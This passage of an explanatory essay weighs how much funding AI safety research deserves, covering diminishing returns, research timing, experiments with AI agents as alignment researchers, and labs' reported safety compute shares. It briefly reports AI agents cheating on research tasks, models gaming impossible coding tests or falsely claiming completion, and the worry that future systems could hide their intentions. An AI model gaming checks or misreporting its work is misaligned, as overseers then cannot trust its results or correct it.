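If the chance is better than about 1 in 3,000, the Pascal objection doesn't apply, because the research is worth funding for the sake of people alive today. Between about 1 in 3,000 and about 1 in 37,000, the donor has to care about future generations for the research to be worth funding, but she doesn't need extreme assumptions about how long humanity will last.

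Below that, the case increasingly depends on later centuries being very safe, and Thorstad's objection becomes serious well before Pascal's does. If the odds are worse than about one in four billion, the research can outperform bednets only if humanity spreads into space, most future minds run on computers, or the Earth supports far more people than Bostrom assumed. An argument for funding it at those odds is a Pascal's mugging, even if the chance of catastrophe is 1%.

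## How much risk does additional safety research remove?

Nobody has measured how much AI safety research lowers the chance of a catastrophe, so funders have to estimate it from how research usually progresses and from experiments on much smaller problems.

People who compare charitable causes often split the return on extra money into three factors:

- Importance is the benefit of solving 1% of the problem.
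- Tractability is the percentage of the problem that 1% more effort would solve.
- Neglectedness is the percentage by which another dollar would increase the total effort.

Multiplying the three factors gives the benefit of spending another dollar. In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2014) derived a similar formula from a model of how research succeeds. His derivation gives tractability a mathematical meaning.

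The research director's expected loss is $10 trillion, so removing 1% of the risk is worth $100 billion. To estimate how much risk more research would remove, she could borrow Jones's assumption that 1% more effort removes 0.01% of the risk. If the world has already spent $10 billion, another $1 million is 0.01% more effort and removes one millionth of the risk. That reduction is worth $10 million, the return she assumed for her first million. If the world had already spent $100 billion, another $1 million would remove only $1 million of expected loss, less than the $3 million she gets from near-term work.

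Funding has a higher return when a problem is neglected, because the first funders usually take the best opportunities. But funders may also have stayed away because they saw no way to make progress, so neglect alone doesn't make a problem worth funding.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

Cotton-Barratt considers a problem that people solve completely once they have spent a certain amount, and not at all before that. He calls this amount the problem's difficulty. With many research problems, nobody can guess the difficulty even to the nearest power of ten. He suggests treating it as equally likely to fall within any doubling of the budget, over some plausible range. If the range runs from *x* to *y*, the chance of success by the time people have spent *z* is

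ln(*z* ÷ *x*) ÷ ln(*y* ÷ *x*).

The table shows the result for a problem that might take anywhere from $1 million to $10 billion.

| Total spent | Chance of having solved the problem | Chance added by the next $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0% | 7.5 percentage points |
| $10 million | 25% | 1.0 |
| $100 million | 50% | 0.11 |
| $1 billion | 75% | 0.011 |

Each doubling of spending adds the same 7.5 points, so returns are logarithmic. A dollar added to $10 million of spending does a tenth as much good as a dollar added to $1 million.

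The table gives the chances before anyone starts work. If researchers have spent $1 billion and know that they haven't succeeded, the next $1 million has a 0.043% chance of solving the problem, about four times the table's figure. The chance is higher because they have ruled out the easier possibilities, which makes each remaining one more likely.

Cotton-Barratt argues that whole research fields also tend to have logarithmic returns. He cites Nicholas Rescher, who observed that first-rate scientific discoveries accumulated at a steady rate while the resources behind them grew exponentially. New drug approvals in the United States show a similar pattern, though other causes may contribute. Returns may fall more slowly in a young field. One study found that in new fields, the number of first-rate contributors grew with the square root of the total number of contributors. If returns in AI safety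 follow the same pattern, a dollar spent after the first $10 million does about a third as much good as a dollar spent after the first $1 million. Discoveries and contributors are easier to count than reductions in risk, but having more of them need not mean less risk.

If returns are logarithmic, there is a limit to how much is worth spending, but it may be high. In the director's example, the world should keep funding safety research until another dollar returns only $3, which happens at a total of about $33 billion. If the loss were ten times larger, the right total would also be ten times larger. When each million removed half as much risk as the last, the same increase in the loss only tripled her budget.

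They also give a small funder very little reason to stop spending. If the world has already spent $10 billion and her first million returns $10 million, her hundredth million still returns $9.9 million. She should spend her entire budget on safety, even though society as a whole should eventually stop.

### When a small budget achieves nothing

Some problems have a known minimum cost, and spending less achieves nothing, as with a half-built bridge. If controlling advanced AI required a $10 billion project that had no value until it was finished, the director's $2 million would help only if other funders supplied the rest. A modest safety budget would then be the worst choice for society, because it would cost money without reducing the risk.

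Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that his model fails in cases like this. If a task includes a predictable part that costs $1 billion, researchers can't complete it for less, however lucky they are with the rest. One difficult sub-question may also delay everything else, so solving the easier ones is poor evidence of progress.

Partial progress on AI safety is probably useful, because a method that catches some dangerous systems helps even if it misses others. But additional methods can remove less risk if they fail in the same ways as existing ones. Three tests that each miss one in ten dangerous systems would together miss one in a thousand if their failures were unrelated, but still one in ten if they all missed the same systems. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) finds that many current safety techniques plausibly fail in the same ways. Some costlier techniques avoid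 these shared failures, but companies afraid of falling behind are unlikely to pay for them.

### Is it too early?

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord argued that people are nearsighted about distant dangers. Someone who spent a decade making AI safer might later find that she had worked on the wrong risk or the wrong part of it, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that later tools would have made it much easier. For these reasons, he thought specific research done at that time could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

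Ord thought other kinds of early work could be worth ten times as much as usual. An hour spent recruiting people could produce a hundred hours of research later, and it is best to correct a bad strategy before people have spent years following it. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so a large budget at the last minute can't replace an early start. He was least certain about this last point.

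He later added a reason to do some specific research early, which he credited to Cotton-Barratt. If dangerous AI arrives soon, few people will have had time to work on it, so each extra hour matters more. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at the following five decades. He used the median estimates of a few colleagues:

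- AI was 0.22 times as likely to arrive in the early period as in the later one.
- Work aimed at early arrival was 1.5 times as relevant, because people could foresee more of what would be useful.
- The later scenario would receive 10 times as much work in total.

Multiplying these gives 3.3, so work on the unlikely early scenario was about three times as valuable as work on the later one. In a second model, where work done now attracts more people to the field, work on the later scenario was about one and a half times as valuable as work on the early one. The two models lead to different preferences between the two kinds of work, but both are consistent with spending money on early danger now, even if it is unlikely.

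Ord's case for waiting is much weaker in 2026. He expected most of the risk from AI to lie 25 to 35 years away, based on survey medians of 2040 and 2050 for roughly human-level AI. AI researchers' latest median estimate for machines that outperform people at every task is 2042, 16 years away. Researchers also have capable systems to study now, although methods that work on these may fail on later ones. But Ord's point about better tools has become stronger, because AI systems can now do some safety research.

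### AI agents as safety researchers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published several experiments of this kind. For one of them, *A3* (2026), Zhang, Sleight and Benton built an agent that, with little human help, reduces problems such as political bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a test based on the problem of supervising AI systems smarter than people. A small language model stood in for the human supervisor and taught a larger one. A score of 0% meant the larger model did no better than its teacher, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

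Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 23%. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 97%. They proposed and tested their own ideas and shared results on a forum. The work cost about $18,000.

The methods did not transfer reliably. The best one scored 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding. The second-best scored 75% on mathematics but made coding worse. Wen, Qiu and colleagues also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems and saw an improvement of half a point, which could have been chance (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right and had the larger model choose it without using the teacher. The researchers disqualified such entries.

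A larger experiment followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten known problems to fix in small language models, including deception and obeying disguised harmful requests. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and each team had up to 48 hours. For each problem, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five public tests, and the researchers kept another test hidden. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's scores in knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

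Anthropic reports that the agents' methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. On every problem, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed ideas for seven of the problems. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the people had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while each agent result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Anthropic's most striking figures, both on deception, are 85% for the agents' best methods and 20% for the average human proposal. Claude's best method on deception was only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues do not treat any of this as a direct comparison.

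In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 was asked to fix an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This test is closer to the task that matters, which is using a weaker system to help make a stronger one safe.

An hour of an agent's work cost about $4 in model use, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Leaving aside the cost of chips, the director could buy about 37 times as many hours for the same money. If returns are logarithmic, that is worth slightly more than five doublings of her research budget. She also has a new reason to wait, since next year's agents may be cheaper and better.

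However, the experiments relied on people to choose the problems and decide how to score them. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck to shift from having ideas to designing good tests, which the director can pay people to do now. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* says choosing which problems matter is still a human strength. The company is least certain about how people would keep AI systems safe if those systems began building their own successors.

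Researchers may have only a short time to use each generation of agents. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI development goes twice as fast, each generation has half as long to help with safety before a more capable one replaces it. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top experts. In this model, safety knowledge gained early is more valuable because it reduces more of the danger still to come. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, with a larger share moved early, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. In both cases, the research removes about half of the accumulated danger, far more than Jones's figure would suggest. But Gan had to assume how strongly safety knowledge reduces danger,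 and describes the results as a conditional scenario rather than an estimate.

### Fixed tests and remaining risk

The agents improved models' scores on safety tests, but that doesn't show how much less likely a catastrophe has become. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers can't safely give a dangerous system the chance to cause a disaster to see what it does. They have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and then judge what the results imply about how the system would behave if it had that chance. Capabilities researchers have less of this problem because they can usually measure what they care about directly.

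Tests can also miss rare failures. If a system does something dangerous once in a million tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks will show no problem 99.9% of the time. The same system would fail about 1,000 times if people gave it a billion tasks. Chen and colleagues note that some failures are too rare or too new to have a test, so the agents have nothing to improve. They also didn't check whether their fixes survive extensive further training.

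Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute worry that automated research could leave people confident in a system that isn't safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive them. Training rewards agents for work that human reviewers approve of, so the remaining mistakes tend to be those that reviewers miss. Agents built from the same model may also repeat one another's mistakes, so a hundred reassuring studies might provide little more evidence than one. Some errors are already common. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time.

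Other sciences correct such errors by trying again, but nobody can do that after human extinction. Bowkis and colleagues say that AI safety therefore lacks safe feedback. This slightly overstates the problem, because researchers can learn something from smaller failures, such as the July attack on Hugging Face. However, they learn less from these failures about future systems that might hide their intentions until it is too late to stop them.

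A funder has to guess at most of the numbers needed to estimate how much risk research removes. Suppose that a tenth of the catastrophe risk comes from failures that tests can detect, research fixes half of those failures, and developers responsible for half of the risk use the fixes. Research would then remove 2.5% of the total risk. Of these three figures, only the share of failures fixed resembles anything in Anthropic's experiments, and that evidence came mostly from small models. If the expected loss is $10 trillion, a 2.5% reduction is worth $250 billion, so research can be worth a great deal even if it leaves nearly all of the risk in place.

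### Safety research that increases risk

Research meant to make AI safer can also make it more capable. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) gives the example that work on making a model more truthful can predictably improve its general abilities. It recommends that researchers report both effects and aim to improve safety by more than it would have improved anyway. Chen and colleagues checked whether their agents' methods made models less capable, but they did not reject methods that made models more capable. Someone could presumably also direct similar agents at capability tests, which are often easier to score.

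Competition can cancel the benefit of safety research even if the research has no direct effect on capability. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) presents a model in which companies choose between safety and performance. After a safety breakthrough, a company can build an equally capable system at lower risk, but it may instead build a more capable system at the old level of risk, as a driver with better brakes might drive faster.

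Modeling Cooperation, a group that helped build the app, explains that this can cancel all the benefit of a small breakthrough. A large breakthrough helps more reliably, because companies eventually reach a point where more performance is too expensive. Reckless companies may already be at that point, in which case even small improvements would make their systems safer. In the model, a breakthrough can also increase total risk, but the group considers this highly unlikely in practice.

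*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some techniques for making AI do what its users want plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably follows instructions is more useful to a terrorist than one that often ignores them. The paper recommends looking for methods that prevent an AI takeover without giving users such fine control, though it doesn't conclude that researchers should give up on the existing techniques.

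The research director can include these dangers in her estimate. Suppose there is an 80% chance that her first $1 million removes one millionth of the risk, and a 20% chance that it speeds up AI development and adds two millionths. On average it removes 0.4 millionths, worth $4 million, which is more than the $3 million from near-term work. If the chance of adding risk is 30%, the average benefit falls to $1 million and she should choose near-term work, even though the research would probably make AI safer.

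## What share of AI research goes to safety now, and what shares have been proposed?

Anthropic estimates that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development in one week of July 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) dates the week to 13 to 20 July and lists alignment, interpretability and evaluation as examples of safety work. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, interpretability research examines what happens inside them, and evaluations test how they behave. The total excludes the machines that serve Anthropic's customers.

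Anthropic published the estimate in September, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It measured compute partly because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, according to a passage quoted in Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). For now, outsiders have to trust Anthropic's figure for that week. The week may not have been typical, since one large training run could change the share considerably. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators inside the company monitor such figures.

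Anthropic also published a figure of 12%, but press accounts disagree about what it measures. A Reuters report in The Business Times, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, says that safety's share rose to 12% "for research carried out by AI itself". Infobae and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* give much the same account. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary reports for Bloomberg that between 6% and 12% of computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* says that AI-driven research made up 12% of research compute, in which case the figure would measure automation rather than safety.

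The Reuters version is probably right. Other outlets support it, and Bloomberg's range makes sense if safety got 6% of all research compute and 12% of the part that AI agents used. Agents could then have used at most half of the research compute, because 12% of half is 6% of the whole. If they used a fifth, safety got 4.5% of the rest.

### Why compute can understate safety work

Anthropic called its figures conservative because it counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. Suppose a company spends 6% of its research compute on work that mainly improves safety, 14% on work that helps both equally, and 80% on work that mainly improves capability. Under Anthropic's rule, its safety share is 6%. Counting half the mixed work as safety would raise the share to 13%, and counting all of it would raise the share to 20%. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much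 of its research is mixed, so outsiders can't tell how much the rule affects its figures.

Safety research often needs less compute than training a leading model, and some of it depends more on human expertise. If each safety researcher used half as much compute as each capability researcher, a 6% share of compute would mean that 11% of the researchers worked on safety. If they used a fifth as much, 24% would. So Anthropic could have far more than 6% of its research staff working on safety while giving safety 6% of its compute. But safety researchers may also use little compute because they are given little.

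This gap between compute and effort should shrink as AI agents do more of the research, which would make a small share of compute stronger evidence of a small share of effort. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used at least $23,000 a day. By comparison, Anthropic paid human researchers in its experiments $150 an hour, which comes to $1,200 for an eight-hour day.

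Anthropic's share is also not a reliable estimate for the whole field. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated that OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Other companies, universities and governments used the rest, and their safety shares could be very different.

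### Staff time

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that the documented workweeks its researchers spent on safety and alignment had risen by 77% from January to September. The increase came partly from new hires and partly from existing researchers who changed what they worked on. Growth sped up after OpenAI responded to the July attack on Hugging Face.

Calculating safety's share in September requires its growth rate, its starting share and the growth rate of everything else. For illustration only, the table uses an assumed share of 5% of research time in January.

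| Growth in all other research time | Safety's share in September |
|---|---|
| None | 8.5% |
| 50% | 5.9% |
| 77% | 5.0% |
| 150% | 3.6% |

OpenAI also said that safety and alignment gained more workweeks than any other major research area, which makes the bottom row less likely. If safety started out no larger than the average of the other areas, its share must have risen, because none of them added as many weeks. But OpenAI's statement is as consistent with a rise from 1% to 1.7% as with a rise from 20% to 30%. The count also covers only human effort, while agents do a growing part of the company's work.

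### Publications

Safety's share of AI research looks smaller when measured by papers. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio et al., 2024) estimates that 1–3% of AI publications are on safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, put the share at about 2% for 2017 to 2022. Both figures are shares of all AI papers, including many that use AI to recognise tumours or predict traffic. They are therefore low partly because AI is so widely used, and the ratio of safety papers to papers on making general-purpose systems more capable would be higher.

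In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke looked only at leading companies. He collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. He gave the titles to a language model, which estimated how likely each publication was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. By his estimates, OpenAI's safety share was rising, DeepMind's was rising slightly, and Anthropic's had fallen, which surprised him given its reputation as the company most concerned with safety.

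Readers pointed out that Finke undercounted Anthropic's safety work because he hadn't included its separate alignment blog, where it publishes many safety posts. They also noted that DeepMind's safety share looks smaller because it does a lot of scientific research that is unrelated to its main language models and that it can publish freely.

The more serious objection is that companies rarely publish research that would help competitors build better models. One reader argued that this makes the question impossible to answer from public data. If a company does 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects, and publishes all of the first but only 10 of the second, half of its publications are about safety. Finke had expected successful capability research to be published after about six months, but the reader said this rarely happens. Finke described his count as an accurate measurement of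 something only doubtfully connected to what he wanted to know. A rising share of safety publications could mean that a company is doing more safety research or that it is publishing less of its other research.

### Grants

Foundations and governments usually announce individual programmes rather than total spending, which makes it hard to calculate a share. In 2025, Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, invited applications for about $40 million in grants for technical AI safety research, and the UK's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. If the world spends $100 billion a year on AI research, as in the earlier illustration, these two programmes together come to about 0.06% of it. That figure excludes other foundation and government programmes. It also excludes what companies spend on their own safety teams, which may well be much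 more.

### What counts as safety research?

Any current or proposed share depends on which work counts as safety research. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, expects regulators to find this very difficult to decide, because companies know more about their own research than regulators do and most projects probably advance both safety and capabilities. Its post *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a legal minimum for safety research that would avoid most of the problem. Companies would have to publish the code and results of everything they ran on the compute reserved for safety. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with all its competitors, so it would have little reason to cheat.

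Requiring publication could also make the research less useful. A company may need to use code that it doesn't want competitors to see to test a safety method on its best model, so it might run the experiment on an older system instead. The group would allow exceptions for code that reveals a model's design. Independent auditors would decide on further exceptions and make sure that companies still publish any advances in capability. The group suggests that auditors could instead check whether the work is safety research and estimate how much the company would gain from using the results in its own products.

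Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, define capability research rather than safety research. They want a definition that experts can apply with broad agreement and that companies can't get around by relabeling their projects. Counting everything an AI company does as capability research would meet both requirements, but they prefer a narrower definition, partly so that companies facing a limit on capability research can use their remaining compute for safety.

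The two authors would rather count harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI development. That makes sense for people who want to limit the speed, but it is less helpful for measuring how much safety research a company does, because counting safety work as capability research makes the safety share look smaller than it is. Anthropic's rule for mixed work also tends to undercount safety research.

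Even with an agreed definition, somebody has to check the figures. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest that companies record every computing job in chip-hours, along with details such as who ran it, which model it used and what data went in. Each company would adjust for differences in chip power, sort the jobs into capability work and everything else, and publish the result. Dean and Larsen think this basic system would be too easy to cheat, but that further auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat.

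In their example, a slowdown cuts capability research from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, and an error of that size wouldn't hide the change. But if the 6% is a share of all the company's compute, the error could be larger than Anthropic's entire safety share. The system would be much better at confirming a slowdown than at showing whether a company had used 3% or 6% of its compute for safety.

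### Three proposed shares

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It set up a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems. The team needed so much compute because it planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one and then run it on a very large scale.

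The pledge was smaller than it sounds because it was a share of the compute OpenAI had in 2023. If the company set aside a fifth of that capacity for all four years while its total capacity doubled each year, the team would get about 5% of the compute available over the whole period. If total capacity tripled each year, the team would get 2%.

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it, when its leaders Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left the company. Leike said publicly that the team had struggled to get compute. *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed people, that the team never received the promised 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Such a pledge is hard to enforce if the company doesn't publish how much compute it has or how that compute is used.

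Bengio and colleagues proposed a larger share, calling on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They argued that the stakes are high, that safety research is progressing slowly, and that spending on safety should be comparable to spending on capabilities. These budgets include salaries as well as compute. "Ethical use" also covers problems such as unfair treatment by algorithms, so a funder could reach a third while spending much less than that on preventing a catastrophe.

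The AI Futures Project suggests legally requiring AI companies to use a minimum share of their compute, for example 25%, for published safety research or donate it to outside safety organisations. Companies would also have to use at least 70% for serving customers, leaving at most 5% for capability research. The proposal is mainly meant to slow AI development, and the safety minimum is partly a way to use the compute that a slowdown would free up. The group also argues that some safety research needs a lot of compute, for experiments or for monitoring AI systems as they run.

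These shares are hard to compare because they are fractions of different totals. The table converts them for two imaginary companies, one that uses 30% of its compute for research and one that uses 70%, with the rest serving customers. Bengio and colleagues proposed their one-third share for budgets, but the table applies it to compute.

| Safety share | Company using 30% for research | Company using 70% for research |
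|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 6% of research compute | 1.8% of all compute | 4.2% of all compute |
| A third of research compute | 10% of all compute | 23% of all compute |
| 25% of all compute | 83% of research compute | 36% of research compute |

Moving from Anthropic's share to the 25% minimum would multiply the first company's safety compute by 14 and the second company's by six. A reader who saw only the headline figures of 6% and 25% would expect a fourfold increase.

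People who say that a small share is enough could therefore mean very different things. Anthropic's 6% is already small, so a company with a similar share could accept their argument and change nothing. Moving from 6% to 7% could satisfy the 72% of surveyed AI researchers who want more safety research, so that finding doesn't settle how large the share should be either.

### Did anyone calculate these shares?

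None of these three figures came from a calculation of how much safety research is worth. OpenAI didn't explain why it chose 20% rather than 10% or 40%. Bengio and colleagues based their figure of one-third on a comparison with current capability spending, which would be a poor guide if companies spend too much on capabilities.

The AI Futures Project used a model to estimate how much its minimums would slow AI progress once AI systems could fully automate software engineering. It assumed that the 25% spent on safety would advance capabilities as much as an extra 5% of compute spent on capability research, so companies would in effect have 10% for improving their models. In this calculation, the project took the 25% as given and didn't estimate how much risk the safety research would remove. Gan's model of safety research instead calculates the best shares, using assumed figures for how much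 the research helps.

The AI Futures Project would start with a minimum safety share of about 5% of all compute. It chose a share small enough that the policy would do no serious harm even if companies effectively spent all of it on capabilities. Auditors and regulators would then adjust the rules until the compute produced safety progress without too much capability progress, and only then raise the minimum to about 25%.

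A household might choose an insurance premium in a similar way, by picking an amount it can afford to lose. This reasoning is a good case for starting with a modest requirement when nobody knows how well it will work, but it doesn't show that 5% would be enough. For the hypothetical company that uses 70% of its compute for research, 5% of total compute is about 7% of research compute, only slightly more than Anthropic reported for that week in July.

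## How should resources be split between useful near-term work and safety?

So far, the research director has funded safety research until her next dollar would do more good in near-term work, which always returned $3 for every $1. In practice, the returns to near-term work fall too, because a funder who has already paid for the best tuberculosis test can only fund the second best next.

The director should therefore move money between near-term work and safety until an extra dollar would do as much good in one as in the other. The two can still get very different amounts, because one may run out of good projects much sooner.

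### A formula for the share

Suppose that returns on both sides are logarithmic, so that each doubling of effort adds the same benefit. The arithmetic is simplest with effort measured in log-units, where adding one log-unit means multiplying effort by about 2.72. If safety gets a share *s* of the budget, the value of the whole budget is, apart from a constant,

*a* × ln(1 − *s*) + *b* × ln(*s*).

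The value of one log-unit of near-term work is *a*. For safety research, the value of one log-unit is

*b* = probability of catastrophe × loss × fraction of the risk removed.

The last dollar does equal good on both sides when *a* ÷ (1 − *s*) = *b* ÷ *s*, which gives

*s* = *b* ÷ (*a* + *b*).

The table uses invented figures to illustrate the formula. A log-unit of near-term work is worth 10, the catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 in the same units, and a log-unit of safety research removes 5% of the risk.

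| Probability of catastrophe | Value of a log-unit of safety research | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.5% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 4.8% |
| 10% | 5 | 33% |

With a 1% risk and $100 million to spend, the director should put $4.8 million into safety. Her next dollar would do about five times as much good in safety as in near-term work if she had put only $1 million into safety, but less than half as much if she had put in $10 million.

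When the probability of loss is low, safety's share of the budget rises almost in proportion to it. The share reaches half when the probability is 20%. It depends only on the product of this probability, the size of the loss and the effectiveness of research, so a tenfold error in any one of the three changes the share by the same amount.

With other figures, the best safety share can be large even when the risk is low. Suppose there is a 1% chance of losing $1,000 trillion and, as Jones assumes, 1% more effort removes 0.01% of the risk. A log-unit of safety research is then worth $100 billion. Suppose also that the world has $100 billion to divide, and that near-term work would return $3 on its last dollar if it received the full amount. A log-unit of near-term work is then worth $300 billion, and the best safety share is 25%.

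Like Jones's rough calculation, the formula always gives a safety budget above zero. A funder who already accepts the floor can use it to choose an amount, but it can't persuade someone who doubts that the first dollar would achieve anything.

The split also depends on how quickly returns diminish. Gan derives a similar rule for returns that grow with the square root of effort, in which each use gets a share proportional to the square of its value. If three uses have values in the ratio 2:1:1, they get four sixths, one sixth and one sixth of the budget. Under logarithmic returns, they would get a half, a quarter and a quarter. Square-root returns diminish more slowly, so the more valuable use gets more of the budget. In the 1% row of the table, near-term work is worth 20 times as much as safety research, and switching to square-root returns at that ratio cuts the safety share from 4.8% to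 0.25%. In the 10% row, the same switch cuts it from 33% to 20%.

The formula gives the best share for all funders combined. Suppose that share is 4.8%. If other funders have already brought the actual share to 6%, the director should add nothing. If they have brought it to only 3%, she should probably give her whole $100 million to safety. She should split her own budget by the formula only if nobody else funds the same work, or if she is setting a policy that other funders will follow.

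### Safety work that is useful at once

Safety research sacrifices less near-term benefit if it also helps today's users. Examples include work on making models follow instructions and stop making things up.

Suppose that every $1 of safety research also produces as much near-term benefit as 50 cents of near-term spending, an overlap of 50%. At a 1% risk, the best safety share then doubles from 4.8% to 9.5%. The loss of near-term benefit is no larger than before, because the safety research makes up for half of the 9.5% diverted to it. In general, the funder divides the original share by one minus the overlap, so an overlap of 30% would raise 4.8% to 6.8%.

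Useful near-term work and safety research may overlap least on the most dangerous problems. For example, few customers today would pay for a way to catch deliberate deception by a system smarter than its testers. A director who gives too much weight to immediate benefits could end up funding ordinary product development under the name of safety.

Companies also have their own reasons to do useful near-term work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gave a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, it would damage the agency's reputation. The supplier can pay for training that makes the model safer for every agency, and each agency can pay for more training that helps only itself.

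Competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit, probably in part because an agency with a better chatbot takes business from its rivals. The supplier has some reason to invest even if nobody blames it for accidents, since it can charge more for a safer model. But it doesn't capture the full benefit, so it may invest too little. A legal minimum raises investment in the model, although a strict one could slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market.

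Tsoy's model covers errors that more training data can reduce, such as toxic language and unqualified advice, and explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. This gives a public funder a reason to discount the near-term benefits of safety work that a company would have paid for anyway. Public money probably adds more where customers can't see the improvement or where the harm would fall on people other than customers.

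### Do distant risks draw attention from present harms?

Some critics object to moving any resources towards a hypothetical catastrophe, because they say talk of distant risks already draws attention from the harm AI does today. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* discusses, told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues similarly that job losses, bias and the concentration of computing power need action now. It quotes Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, as saying that AI is "already killing us today" through unemployment, surveillance and disinformation. The paper also relies on the claim that AI had shown no sign of improving itself, which is harder to defend since METR found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

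*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers a version of the complaint in which talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, and the hype distracts people from present harms. The paper doubts the first step because ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, which could in turn explain the growing fear. It doubts the second because more investment doesn't necessarily mean less attention to present harms. It is more sympathetic to the complaint that technology executives could distract from these harms by resisting regulation and promising to regulate themselves.

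The best experimental evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and some in the United Kingdom. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed mainly in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

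As intended, the headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate harms | Change in an earlier experiment | Change in the third experiment |
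|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the increase of 0.18 is clearly more than chance once Hoes and Gilardi allow for the many hypotheses they tested. The one fall, of 0.42, narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it did not reappear in the third and largest experiment. In that experiment, people in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

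This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or jobs. It is much weaker evidence about budgets. People rated each risk separately, so they could worry more about one without worrying less about another, whereas a funder can spend each dollar only once. Participants also read the headlines just once, and years of coverage might have a different effect. Hoes is suitably cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

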